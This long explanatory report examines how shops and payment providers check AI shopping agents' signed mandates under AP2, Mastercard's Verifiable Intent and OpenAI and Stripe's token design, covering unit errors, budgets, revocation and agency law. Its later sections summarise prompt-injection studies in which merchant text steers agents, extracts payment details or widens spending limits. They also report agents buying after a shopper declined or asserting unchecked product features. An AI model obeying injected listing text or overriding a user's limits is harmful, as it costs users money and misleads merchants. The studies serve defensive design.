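The split is mainly for privacy, since each party receives only what it needs. A shop that knew the user would pay up to $200 would also have little reason to offer its $180 pair, or might raise that pair's price to $199.

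Under agency law, however, a limit binds the shop mainly when the shop has notice of it. If a credential provider's software fails and lets a $260 payment through, a shop that received only the checkout mandate could say it had no way to see the $200 limit. The shop knows that a payment mandate exists but can't inspect it, so the old rule about documents open to inspection doesn't seem to apply. The user might reply that the processor saw the payment mandate and that its knowledge counts as the shop's, because the processor works for the shop. It is hard to predict how a court would rule.

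But if the shop also acts as the credential provider, for example because it keeps the user's card on file, it receives the payment mandate and has to check the amount itself. A large retailer with millions of saved cards could easily be in this position, and it would have little excuse for charging $260.

### Cents and dollars

The documentation isn't consistent about units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in a price limit as a whole number of cents, and the full shoe example follows this with 20000. But the short sample directly below the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. The shoe example also gives the cart's price as 199.0 in the readable version and 19900 in the encoded version. The documentation gives no unit for a running budget, and its sample shows 1000.00.

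How much harm a mix-up does depends on its direction. If the agent's software writes 200, meaning dollars, and the credential provider reads it as cents, the user has a limit of $2 and can't buy any shoes. The shop loses a sale, and somebody will probably notice quickly. If the software writes 20000, meaning cents, and the credential provider reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000. Ordinary orders would still go through, so the mistake could stay hidden until an agent overspent badly.

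The expensive mistake is more likely to come from comparing two numbers in different units. If the mandate's limit is stored as 20000 cents ($200) and the software compares it with a cart total of 260.0 dollars, it will approve the $260 order. It would also approve a $2,600 one. Multiplying every cart total by 100 isn't a safe fix, because some currencies have no smaller unit. In Japanese yen, for example, a limit of 20000 means ¥20,000.

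These errors are in examples, and the written rule for the price limit is clear, but programmers often copy examples. A company that checks payment mandates should refuse amounts that aren't whole numbers and run the $209 order as a test before going live.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard published Verifiable Intent in March 2026 after developing it with Google. It is compatible with AP2 and carries much of the same information, but it always begins with a credential for the user. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the project's introduction to draft version 0.1, describes three layers for a purchase in the user's absence:

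| Layer | Signed by | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | User's identity, last four digits of the card, public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | User's device | User's limits, public key of the agent | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | Final cart for the shop, final payment details for the network | About 5 minutes |

In Mastercard's example, a user asks an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Layer 1 already exists at that point. Her device signs the limits as layer 2, and the agent signs layer 3 once it has found the goods. The shop follows the signatures back from the agent's key to the user's device and then to the credential provider. If the user confirms the final cart herself, the agent makes no decisions and there is no layer 3. Layer 2 then holds the final details and lasts about 15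 minutes.

The agent signs the cart and the payment separately, and a shared hash links them, as in AP2. An outside draft posted at the IETF lists Verifiable Intent's types of limit. For checkout, they are allowed merchants and line items. For payment, they are allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and a reference to the matching mandate. AP2 has all of these and adds limits on the payment method, the payment date and the company that initiates a bank payment. (Mastercard's sample code covers five types, so the list may still be changing.)

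Mastercard distinguishes limits that software enforces, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive details such as brand, color and size, which only provide context. If the user's description is "blue shoes" but the list of acceptable products includes the code for a red pair, the red pair passes the software's check. A shop that reads the description could still notice the conflict and ask about it.

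Verifiable Intent gives a shop stronger evidence than an AP2 mandate signed by an agent provider, because it carries the user's own signature. But its permissions can last much longer than the hour in AP2's example, and a user who approved a purchase 29 days ago may have bought the racket elsewhere since. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, wrote in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that retailers could use Verifiable Intent to decide whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation, and that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the following months.

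Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines how parties create and share the user's permission, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. But the two overlap considerably, because AP2 has its own signed chain from the user's limits to the final cart. A shop that can check one will already have most of the logic it needs to check the other.

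### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's payment token

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe chose a simpler design for the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which they published in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. In the original design, the user reviews and confirms the order in the chat. OpenAI then sends her payment details to the shop's processor with an allowance that specifies one merchant, one checkout session, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token with these restrictions, and OpenAI passes it to the shop to charge. Stripe calls its version of this token the Shared Payment Token.

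If the user confirms the purchase of the $199 shoes, the allowance is 19900 cents for that shop. The processor should refuse a charge of $209, a charge from another shop or a charge after the expiry time, so a thief who copied the token could do very little with it.

The token contains no signed list of the items the user approved, so the shop can't check the cart against one, and an order for the wrong shoe at $199 would go through. The shop relies on OpenAI to have shown the user the right cart and waited for her confirmation. That is reasonable when she has just confirmed the sale on screen. If an agent used the same kind of token while she was away, the maximum would show only what the agent provider had decided to allow, which could differ from what she had asked for.

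The shop has less to do under this design, which may be a bigger advantage than it sounds. It charges a token through its processor, much as it already does for other online payments, and doesn't have to verify a chain of signatures or solve a matching problem. Many small shops would probably implement this check correctly and get AP2's item check wrong.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance

Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance on April 28, 2026. FIDO is an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords with a key on the user's device. According to FIDO Alliance (2026), its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will use the two contributions to develop specifications for purchases by agents. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group is studying how users delegate actions to agents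 more generally. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

Having rival networks lead the payments group improves the chances of a common format but doesn't guarantee one soon. FIDO announced in April that the work had begun, and Kaushik explained the plan in May without giving a date for a specification. On September 18, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described a basic question as unresolved: when an agent starts a transaction, who is really on the other end, and how could anyone confirm it?

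On September 1, EMVCo (2026) published a related draft framework for card payments, open for comment until September 30. It focuses on cases where the parties must manage a user's permission over time. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo's proposed "Intent Services" would let the parties to a payment register a user's permission and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction. A shop could then look up a permission as well as receive one from the agent. EMVCo may also develop a marker to show the parties that an agent was involved, which would be useful even to a shop that never reads a mandate.

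Shops therefore have several formats to consider. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies are trying to make their protocols work together. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and warns merchants against waiting for one. That seems like good advice for a large retailer, but a small shop could reasonably leave the choice to its processor, as long as somebody compares the items with the mandate.

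### How far shops use mandates

Nothing in AP2's documentation suggests that shops check many mandates yet. Its sample purchases use mock payment providers, so no money moves, and its FAQ places purchases fully delegated to agents "in the near future". Shops can build on the published code, but public figures on how many have done so are hard to find. The best available number for Verifiable Intent measures only developers' interest. By April 20, about six weeks after its launch, 47 people had starred the project on GitHub.

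Agents are buying things anyway. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, notes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. He also reports that Meta's Muse reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days, and that shopping was its most common use. But most agent orders on Forter's network come through shops' normal pages, which have no step for presenting a mandate. If a shop on that network installed AP2 now, it would probably still receive most of its agent orders without a mandate.

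Users may also hesitate to sign open mandates. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment. The others would presumably want to see the cart first, so a confirmed checkout or a token limited to one purchase would be enough for them.

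## Checking running totals, repeat use and withdrawn permission

A shop can check the product in an order by comparing it with the mandate, but it can't check a total budget that way, because the amount left depends on what the agent has bought elsewhere. A mandate also can't show whether the agent has used it before, or whether the user withdrew permission after signing it. Someone has to record these facts, and the counterparty has to be able to consult that record or rely on someone who does.

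Other limits depend on facts outside the purchase. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, propose an extension to Mastercard's format that would let a user require, for example, that a stock exchange be open or that a wallet hold enough money. An outside party would sign a fresh statement of the fact, and whoever checks the mandate must not accept the agent's word. This version of their draft expired on November 12, 2026, but the rule also makes sense for budgets.

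### Two $300 orders under a $500 budget

Suppose a user signs a mandate that lets her agent spend up to $500 in total on camping gear at two shops. The agent orders a $300 tent from one and a $300 sleeping bag from the other. Each order passes when checked on its own, because the product and shop are permitted and the price is under $500, but together they cost $600, which exceeds the limit.

Under AP2, the parties would see different parts of this:

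| Party | Orders it sees | Does it see the $500 budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop | Its own | No |
| Each shop's processor | Those from the shops it serves | Yes, if the payment token carries the mandate |
| Credential provider | Both | Yes |
| Card network | Both, if they use the same network | Only if the credential provider shares the mandate |
| Issuer | Both, if they use the same card | Only if somebody passes it on |
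| Agent provider | Both | Yes |

The agent provider could stop the second order, but neither shop can tell whether it would. If the shops shared their order records, each would learn what its customers buy from competitors. The credential provider, the network or the issuer therefore has to keep the shared count. In AP2, the credential provider is usually best placed to do this because it can withhold the payment token for the second order before the shop packs it.

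Even the credential provider can miss the overspending, because AP2 lets a mandate list several acceptable cards or accounts. If one provider holds the card used for the tent and another holds the card used for the sleeping bag, neither sees both orders. The simplest remedy is to tie each budget to one credential provider.

### How AP2 counts past spending

AP2 defines two limits that require a record of earlier use. A budget sets a maximum total, and whoever checks it must add the new amount to the amounts from all earlier closed mandates. After the tent purchase, the running total is $300. The sleeping bag would bring it to $600, which exceeds the budget, so the check fails. A recurrence limit sets how often the agent may reuse the mandate, from daily to annually or on demand, and can also set how many times in all.

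The definitions require someone to track past use, but they don't specify which of the companies that verify payment mandates should do it. If each shop's processor kept its own count, both orders would pass.

The budget rule also adds every approved amount to the total but has no step for subtracting refunds. If a user returns the tent, her agent may be unable to buy another. The check on the number of payments could be off by one, because it passes when the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". If the software counts only earlier payments, a mandate for 12 payments allows a thirteenth.

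### AP2's rule against presenting a mandate again

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tells an agent not to present an open mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, to stop the agent from approving several carts with one mandate. Taken literally, this rule would prohibit the monthly payments that a recurrence limit allows. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also tells the agent to narrow an open mandate after a successful purchase, which "often" ends the mandate's use. The rule is therefore probably meant to prevent overlapping attempts.

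The bigger problem is that the rule works only if the agent follows it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, yet it makes the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model, responsible for not signing overlapping mandates. An attacker who controls the model through prompt injection can make it ignore the rule. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates or invalidate tokens they've already issued, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

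AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary software checks each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. The software would refuse a hijacked model's request for a second signature. This should work if the agent provider builds it properly, but a shop can't tell from the mandate whether the provider has done so. Credential providers have the option to reject overlapping mandates, and they would do better to treat it as a duty.

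A shop can at least catch repeat use at its own store by recording every open mandate it accepts. If the same mandate arrives with a second order, the shop can ask its processor whether the payment mandate allows reuse.

### Reserving the money first

Adding up past spending isn't enough if both orders arrive at almost the same moment. The software handling the tent and the software handling the sleeping bag both read a running total of $0 before either purchase has changed it, so the credential provider approves both.

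The Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues designed around company authority records, prevents this by reserving spending capacity before it gives permission to pay. The check and the reservation form one atomic step, meaning that no other request can come between them. If *B* is the budget, *S* the amount already spent and *R* the amount reserved for pending orders, a new order for amount *a* passes only if

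*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *B*,

and the same step then adds *a* to *R*. For the camping gear:

1. The tent passes, because 0 + 0 + 300 is less than 500. The system reserves $300.
2. The sleeping bag fails, because 0 + 300 + 300 is more than 500.
3. When the shop charges for the tent, the $300 moves from reserved to spent. If the shop cancels the order, the system should release the money.

After the reservation, the protocol issues its single-use payment credential. Card issuers similarly hold part of a customer's credit limit for an approved charge. The main drawback of reservations is that an agent can tie up the budget with orders it never completes, so they need an expiry time.

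Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks an agent's history and budget to reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

### Copies of the same order

A credential provider also has to deal with a closed mandate that arrives twice. An attacker may have copied it from a server log, or an honest agent may have sent it again after losing its connection. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, propose a verifier that sits between agents and shops. The researchers, who work at eBay, give it two checks beyond the signature and the time:

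- For single use, each mandate contains a nonce (a one-time value), which the verifier checks against a shared register and records there in one atomic step.
- For context binding, each mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The verifier computes this hash again from the request and refuses if the two differ.

In simulations with a mock merchant, the full verifier stopped every attack, while a version that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. The single-use check alone stopped repeated orders in the same context but missed mandates redirected to another merchant or task. Context binding alone stopped the redirected mandates but missed the repeated orders. With both checks, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions per second, and checking the signature took most of that time.

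The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the two checks rule out exactly the attacks that Lan and colleagues tried. The overhead figures are more useful, although the memory estimate is too low for a busy system. The register peaked at about 12 MB, but the test ran for only ten seconds and produced about 100,000 entries. At the same rate, a register that keeps entries for 60 seconds would hold 600,000, or roughly 72 MB, which is still very little for a server.

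Lan and colleagues cite AP2's original announcement from September 2025. In version 0.2, the cart hash in closed mandates should already stop most attempts to redirect a mandate to another shop, but the single-use check would still be a useful addition.

Checking for reused one-time values wouldn't protect the camping budget, because the tent and the sleeping bag have separate closed mandates with different values, each used only once. A verifier also needs a way to handle honest retries. If the shop's reply is lost and the agent tries again, a bare refusal won't show whether the first attempt bought the tent. The shop should respond to an exact repeat by resending the original receipt.

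### Finding out that the user has withdrawn permission

The user may want to cancel because she has borrowed a tent or because the agent is misbehaving. AP2's verification rules include no step for checking whether she has withdrawn a mandate. BIAN, a banking standards body, makes a similar criticism in its *Agent Governance Protocol*, which promotes its own design and uses terms from an earlier version of AP2. The paper says that removing an agent from an approved list requires a manual update at every processor, and that a compromised agent keeps running in the meantime.

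AP2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, and leaves others to define how users could manage them through outside apps. A user who is suspicious of her agent should contact the credential provider, which can refuse to release more tokens, rather than rely on the agent to cancel its own permission.

A counterparty that has to find out for itself has three main options:

| Method | How long can a withdrawn permission still work? | Who learns about the deal? | What if the status service is offline? |
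|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Until the credential expires | Nobody new | Current credentials still work, but the agent may be unable to renew them |
| Status list, which the counterparty downloads | Until it gets an updated list | The publisher sees the download but not which entry matters | The counterparty can use its saved copy until that is too old |
| Live query | Usually seconds after the service records the withdrawal | The service learns which credential is in use, and where | The counterparty must refuse or take a risk |

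Short expiry is the simplest option and works well for an agent that buys one pair of shoes in the next hour, but not for one that waits three weeks for a price to drop. That user needs a long-lived mandate, and she is also more likely to change her mind before it expires.

Live queries are the fastest, but they give the status service a record of the user's shopping. If the service doesn't answer, the shop must either refuse every order, which stops its agent sales during an outage, or accept them, which lets an attacker get around a withdrawal by blocking the query.

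A status list is a reasonable compromise for most orders if it covers enough users that downloading it reveals little about any of them. Blackburn and colleagues would choose between a recent snapshot and a live check based on the transaction's risk. *AAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, combines short-lived permissions with withdrawal notices that must reach other organizations within a time limit.

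For many purchases, the shop may not have to check, because the credential provider or issuer can refuse the payment. A mail service or a supplier that ships furniture on credit has no payment to wait for, so it needs one of the three methods.

### Withdrawing one link in a chain

Withdrawn permission is harder to check when agents pass work to one another. Suppose a firm authorizes agents A and C to buy chairs, and both authorize agent B to do so. B passes the work to agent D, which another company runs. A then withdraws its permission from B. B can still buy chairs under C's permission, so a supplier should continue to deal with B and D. If C had never authorized B, the supplier should refuse both B and D.

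Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a general rule. Let *G* be the network of delegations, *e* the withdrawn link, and reach(*G*) the set of agents connected to the firm through valid delegations. The agents that lose their permission are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

meaning those that were connected before the withdrawal and are not connected after it. The calculation covers one kind of permission at a time, so C's permission to buy paper wouldn't let B keep buying chairs.

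Simpler methods can cancel too much or too little. Canceling everything below the withdrawn link would stop B and D even though C's permission stands. Canceling only within one company's systems could leave D active after its last valid connection is gone. If A and C both withdraw from B at once and the system checks each withdrawal separately, B appears to have another connection each time, so the system cancels nothing. In about 21% of test cases on random networks, this mistake left at least one agent active that should have lost its permission.

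Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of agent workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building such workflows. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had permission from more than one source. They then tested 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link. Canceling everything below the link gave the right result in only 35.7% of cases, and canceling within one company did so in 49.0%.

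VERA's rule was right every time because it also defined the right answer. A better test is whether a supplier can check a withdrawal of permission without asking a central service. VERA's verifier accepted all 500 valid proofs and rejected all 260 that omitted part of the evidence. Checking a proof for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a supplier would do this only when it received news of a withdrawal. The workflows were controlled tests, so the results don't show how often businesses will face these problems.

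Under the rule, permission from any one source is enough, so it doesn't suit a payment that needs two approvers. VERA also doesn't specify how quickly news of a withdrawal travels. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the damage as *v*(TTL + *δ*), where *v* is the agent's rate of activity, TTL is how long a counterparty relies on saved information, and *δ* is how long the news takes to arrive. If the counterparty keeps its information for ten minutes and the news takes five, an agent that places two orders a minute could place 30 more after permission is withdrawn.

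### When does a withdrawal bind the counterparty?

The user may have to pay for orders her agent places during this delay. Under § 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, withdrawing permission ends the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice. Under § 3.11, that does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. A user who cancels at noon may therefore owe for a tent the agent orders at 12:20. Similarly, under § 3.07, the user's death ends the agent's authority with respect to a counterparty only when the counterparty has notice of the death.

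Chest of Books' *Sec 279 Termination Of Agent's Authority*, an extract from an old legal treatise, states that a principal must notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and others likely to be misled. A consumer can't write to every online shop. A public status list could replace individual notices, but it shouldn't count as notice to a shop that has no reason to check it, just as a spending limit posted on the user's own website shouldn't.

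The outcome should depend largely on the credential. If it gives the address of a status list, a shop that accepts this kind of credential has reason to know that it should check the list. Ignoring the list would be much like discarding a mandate unread, so the shop would probably lose a dispute.

A shop that did check may still have missed a recent withdrawal. If the publisher updates the list every hour and the shop has the latest copy, its belief in the agent's authority seems reasonable, and the user bears the risk until the next update. The outcome is less clear if the shop tried to check but the service was offline. A court might think it careless to ship $5,000 of furniture without trying again, even though an unanswered query isn't notice of a withdrawal. An expiry date raises fewer of these questions because it is in the credential the shop receives.

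The treatise also states that an agent's authority to perform a single act ends once the agent performs it, even if no one else is notified. Under that rule, a second shop that received a used one-purchase mandate would lose even if it had no way to know about the first purchase. The second shop would fare better under the test in § 3.11, especially if the credential provider had approved the payment. By the same reasoning, the user in the camping gear example would probably owe both shops, $600 in all, despite her $500 budget, because neither shop could see the other's order.

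## When the credential is valid but the purchase is wrong

Suppose an order for shoes passes every check described so far, but the user opens the box and finds a pair she would never have chosen. The signatures show that she approved certain limits and that her agent picked this pair within them, but not why the agent picked it.

Someone may have manipulated the agent, for instance through text in a product listing. Or the user may have left something out of her instruction, and the agent guessed wrong. The shop receives the same valid mandate either way.

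AP2 is designed on the assumption that some manipulation will succeed. Its security guidance lists the threat that prompt injection will lead a shopping agent to choose malicious products or make poor decisions, and it offers two protections. The merchant's signature protects the integrity of the offer, and the mandate's limits ensure that the worst-case damage is "strictly bounded". The signature is little help when the merchant who signs the cart also wrote the misleading text. The limits still help, but less so when they are broad. A mandate to buy anything for up to $2,000 allows much more harm than a mandate to buy one listed pair of shoes for up to $200.

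### Text that steers the agent

In January, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested a shopping system they had built on AP2's first version. Its four agents all ran on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model, and the request was always for basketball shoes for outdoor use. They ran 30 trials:

- In ten ordinary trials, the agent ranked the products sensibly.
- In ten trials, a merchant's product description contained hidden instructions. The agent ranked that merchant's product first every time, and six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's wishes, such as a preferred brand.
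- In ten trials, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' payment data out of the system and succeeded twice.

The samples are small, so two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. The second set also measured rankings rather than purchases, and a user who was present could still have rejected the product.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test, published in September, on the unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and an honest agent provider. The attacker was a merchant who could write anything in its own product descriptions. These are the results for the inexpensive Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, or their successor:

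| What the merchant's text changed | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| The items, prices or total in the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| Which of the displayed products the agent recommended | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73% | 63–81% |

The first two attacks gave the agent instructions, which a model can learn to ignore. The third only made a factual claim, for example about stock, that led the agent to prefer a more expensive product. This attack is harder to detect because honest shops also tell customers when something is out of stock, and the resulting cart contains a real product at its displayed price.

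Louck and colleagues improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, and the table gives the success rates from the last round. In the first round, the attacks succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker could achieve against these models.

Some models are much easier to mislead than others, but price and capability don't reliably predict which. The factual claim worked on all seventeen Google models tested, at rates from 23% to 73%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was misled much more often (62%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (23%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Opus 5 often checked the claim with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Newer models may behave differently, and a shop usually can't tell which model a customer's agent runs on.

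Louck and colleagues also tried the factual claim on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the text into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same text from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so for a control page without the claim. There were few trials, but the difference is clear, and it matters because agents normally read product listings by fetching pages.

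They reported the attack on payment details to AP2's vendor, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity. The attack still worked on the current sample code when they published.

Honest shops have reason to worry about this too. A competitor's false claim can cost them a sale. They may also publish such text unknowingly, because marketplaces display descriptions from many sellers and most shops display customer reviews.

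### Limits that are missing or too wide

AP2's protection depends on someone setting the limits. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases made with the user present creates both mandates with no limits. The software that checks limits reports no violation when the list is empty, so any cart passes.

In AP2's defense, the user is supposed to review the finished cart in that case. She would probably notice a second pair of shoes or a price of $400. But if the cart shows one pair at $199, she can't tell that the agent passed over a suitable pair at $150 because of a false claim that it was out of stock.

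The sample agent that makes purchases while the user is absent sets a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to manipulated orders from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 orders that redirected the payment, and a maximum equal to the requested price rejected all 534 with an inflated price. However, all 597 orders with an unrequested extra item passed the price limit because the total hadn't changed. AP2's list of permitted items should catch an extra that appears as a separate item, but the test didn't include that list.

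A merchant can also influence the limits before the user signs them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) catalogs 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2. It rates eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol and includes five demonstrations that cover those eight.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50 and then leaves. Before she goes, the following happens:

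1. The agent's software includes a component that should warn her if the proposed mandate exceeds her request. An earlier update has made it too willing to accept explanations.
2. The merchant's product terms suggest that checkout may need some extra room, and its quote gives a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee.
3. The agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money.
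4. The approval screen presents the higher maximum as room for checkout costs. The user sees no warning and approves it.

The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. Every check passes, because the mandate she signed allows $80.

Aviv and colleagues don't report how often these attacks succeed. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so they ran the demonstrations on a system they had built. The results show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be. They recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on payees, and reject a maximum above the user's stated limit. That seems like the right place for the check, because an honest shop that received this mandate would never learn about the $50.

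Another demonstration uses AP2's sample code, which lets the agent attach risk information to a payment, including a claim that the user passed an extra identity check. Nobody verifies where the claim came from, so a thief with a stolen card could run an agent that makes it falsely. The credential provider and the payment processor should ignore risk information unless a party they trust has signed it.

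### A defense and its gaps

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP, which has a separate check for each of their three attacks:

- **For payment details,** the agent no longer says whose account it wants. A server works that out from the user's login and issues a single-use token for one cart and one merchant.
- **For the cart,** software records the listings that the agent saw. It rejects a cart with an item that no listing showed, a changed price, too many units, a total that doesn't add up or a different payee.
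- **For the choice of product,** the user has to confirm if the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, unless she has set a budget.

The first two checks stopped the attacks they target without blocking any legitimate purchases. But they accepted all 68 carts in which a factual claim had changed the agent's choice, since nothing in those carts was inconsistent. The third check flagged all 68, but it also interrupted honest shoppers. Of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it asked for confirmation on all 16 that had no budget and none of the 8 that had one. The whole defense takes roughly 20 milliseconds of computing time per purchase.

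The 68 out of 68 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match, and the third check tests for that. A merchant who promoted a product at the cheapest price would go unnoticed.

A more serious gap is that a budget turns off the confirmation for purchases within it. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget leaves the protection intact, but this seems true only for products that exceed the budget. A user with a $200 budget would not be asked to confirm when a false claim moves her agent from a $150 pair to a $199 pair. Users who leave an agent to shop alone will usually set a budget, so this may be the most common case.

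A shop also can't run most of A-VIP by itself, because the record of what the agent saw comes from the agent's side. The shop can compare the cart with its own listings, which would catch a changed price but not a purchase that the agent should have made elsewhere.

### Gaps in the instruction

Even without an attacker, an agent can follow an instruction exactly and buy something useless. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every condition the traveler set, but it leaves her only one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that she never authorized the purchase, because anyone who asks for a ticket wants one they can use.

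Goodwin expects disputes to be mostly about details the parties never mentioned, since nobody can specify every contingency. An airline could notice that a connection is too short to clear customs, because it knows the schedule and the airport and probably has a good idea of how long customs takes. It would have more trouble recognizing a six-hour layover as a mistake, because some travelers accept one for a lower fare and others would pay to avoid it.

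Sellers can generally notice problems with the product or the order itself, but not problems that depend on the user's plans:

| Gap in the instruction | Can the seller see it? | Who else could? |
|---|---|---|
| The connection is too short for customs | Yes, from its own schedule | The agent provider, if its software checks |
| The cart holds a lens that doesn't fit the camera | Yes, from its product data | The agent provider, if its software checks |
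| The shoes are final sale, and the user wanted to try them on | Only that they are final sale | The user, and the agent provider if she mentioned it |
| The user needed running shoes and the agent bought brogues | Usually not | The user, and the agent provider if she mentioned it |
| The user already bought a pair elsewhere | No | The user, and perhaps the agent provider |

An AP2 mandate fills few of these gaps for the seller, because AP2's standard checkout limits have no field for the user's purpose, the delivery date or return rights. In AP2's shoe example, the shop's signed cart includes "30-day returns", but the mandate has no return requirement to check this against. A user who will only buy shoes she can return has no standard way to tell the shop so.

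The agent provider is in a better position because it has the conversation with the user and often her earlier orders. According to Goodwin, the provider can either assume that a purchase is authorized once the most important conditions are met, or make the user review the terms every time, which is safer but makes the product less attractive. Goodwin suggests that providers at least define how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user didn't mention.

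A single default for all users wouldn't work well, because people differ in how much they want to leave to an agent. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to imagine themselves as particular shoppers and decide whether an agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy, for 270 possible purchases of clothing or hotel stays. They often disagreed with one another, but each person's answers followed a pattern. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's answers predicted the others with a median score of 0.79.

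An agent provider could learn a user's preferences this way, but a shop she uses twice a year couldn't. The sixteen AI models in the study went further than the participants would have allowed. Some bought a product even after reporting that they lacked the evidence to tell whether it suited the user. The comparison is limited because the participants were playing a role and weren't spending their own money.

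### How often agents choose wrongly

In Visa's trial, 57% of shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Several 2026 benchmarks produced similar or lower success rates, although they define success differently.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products. Some requirements were in the request, some were in the shopper's profile, and the agent could learn others only by asking. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a correct product in 57.1% of tasks, and the weakest in 19.5%.

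Average accuracy fell from 51.8% on requests with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% on requests with three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect, so the length of the request wasn't the main difficulty. Three of the models asked the shopper a question in only 10–20% of tasks. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, but the models that asked early did no better on the implied requirements, so asking the right questions probably matters more than how many are asked.

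*RealWorldShop* (2026) found a similar pattern in longer conversations. Agents did best with explicit requests for a single item and struggled more with ambiguous requests and bundles. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), eight models with downloadable weights each made 100 shopping trips and produced exactly the right cart in 30% to 57% of them. The model that achieved the shopper's goal most often also tended to buy too much. An item list in the mandate could prevent these extra purchases.

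Two other studies looked at why agents fail:

- In 27 of 69 failed runs in *Shopping Companion* (2026), the agent claimed that a product had features it hadn't checked, typically because it had guessed them from the title.
- In *ShopSimulator* (2026), nearly 80% of the errors that Claude-4-Sonnet made at the buying step in failed runs were purchases without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had rejected the product.

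Several of these models are well behind today's best, so current agents may do considerably better. Some of the tasks were also deliberately difficult. A shop shouldn't conclude that half of its agent orders are mistakes, especially as many real orders are for one clearly named product. It can expect more trouble with gifts, bundles and anything that has to fit something the user already owns.

### What a seller can still do

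A merchant can't inspect the agent's reasoning, but it controls much of what the agent reads. AP2 makes the merchant responsible for the integrity of its inventory, prices and discounts. Signing this information commits the merchant to it but doesn't make it true. If the merchant signs a listing that describes canvas shoes as waterproof, the user at least has firm evidence of what the merchant promised.

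Few shops seem to provide such evidence before a purchase. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) examined four large merchants in detail and found no signed offer at any of them before the point of purchase. The only record of the terms the agent had seen was the agent's own. The websites' machine-readable data also contained errors, including unfilled template text in place of a product name. The accuracy of product titles deserves particular care because agents readily guess features from them.

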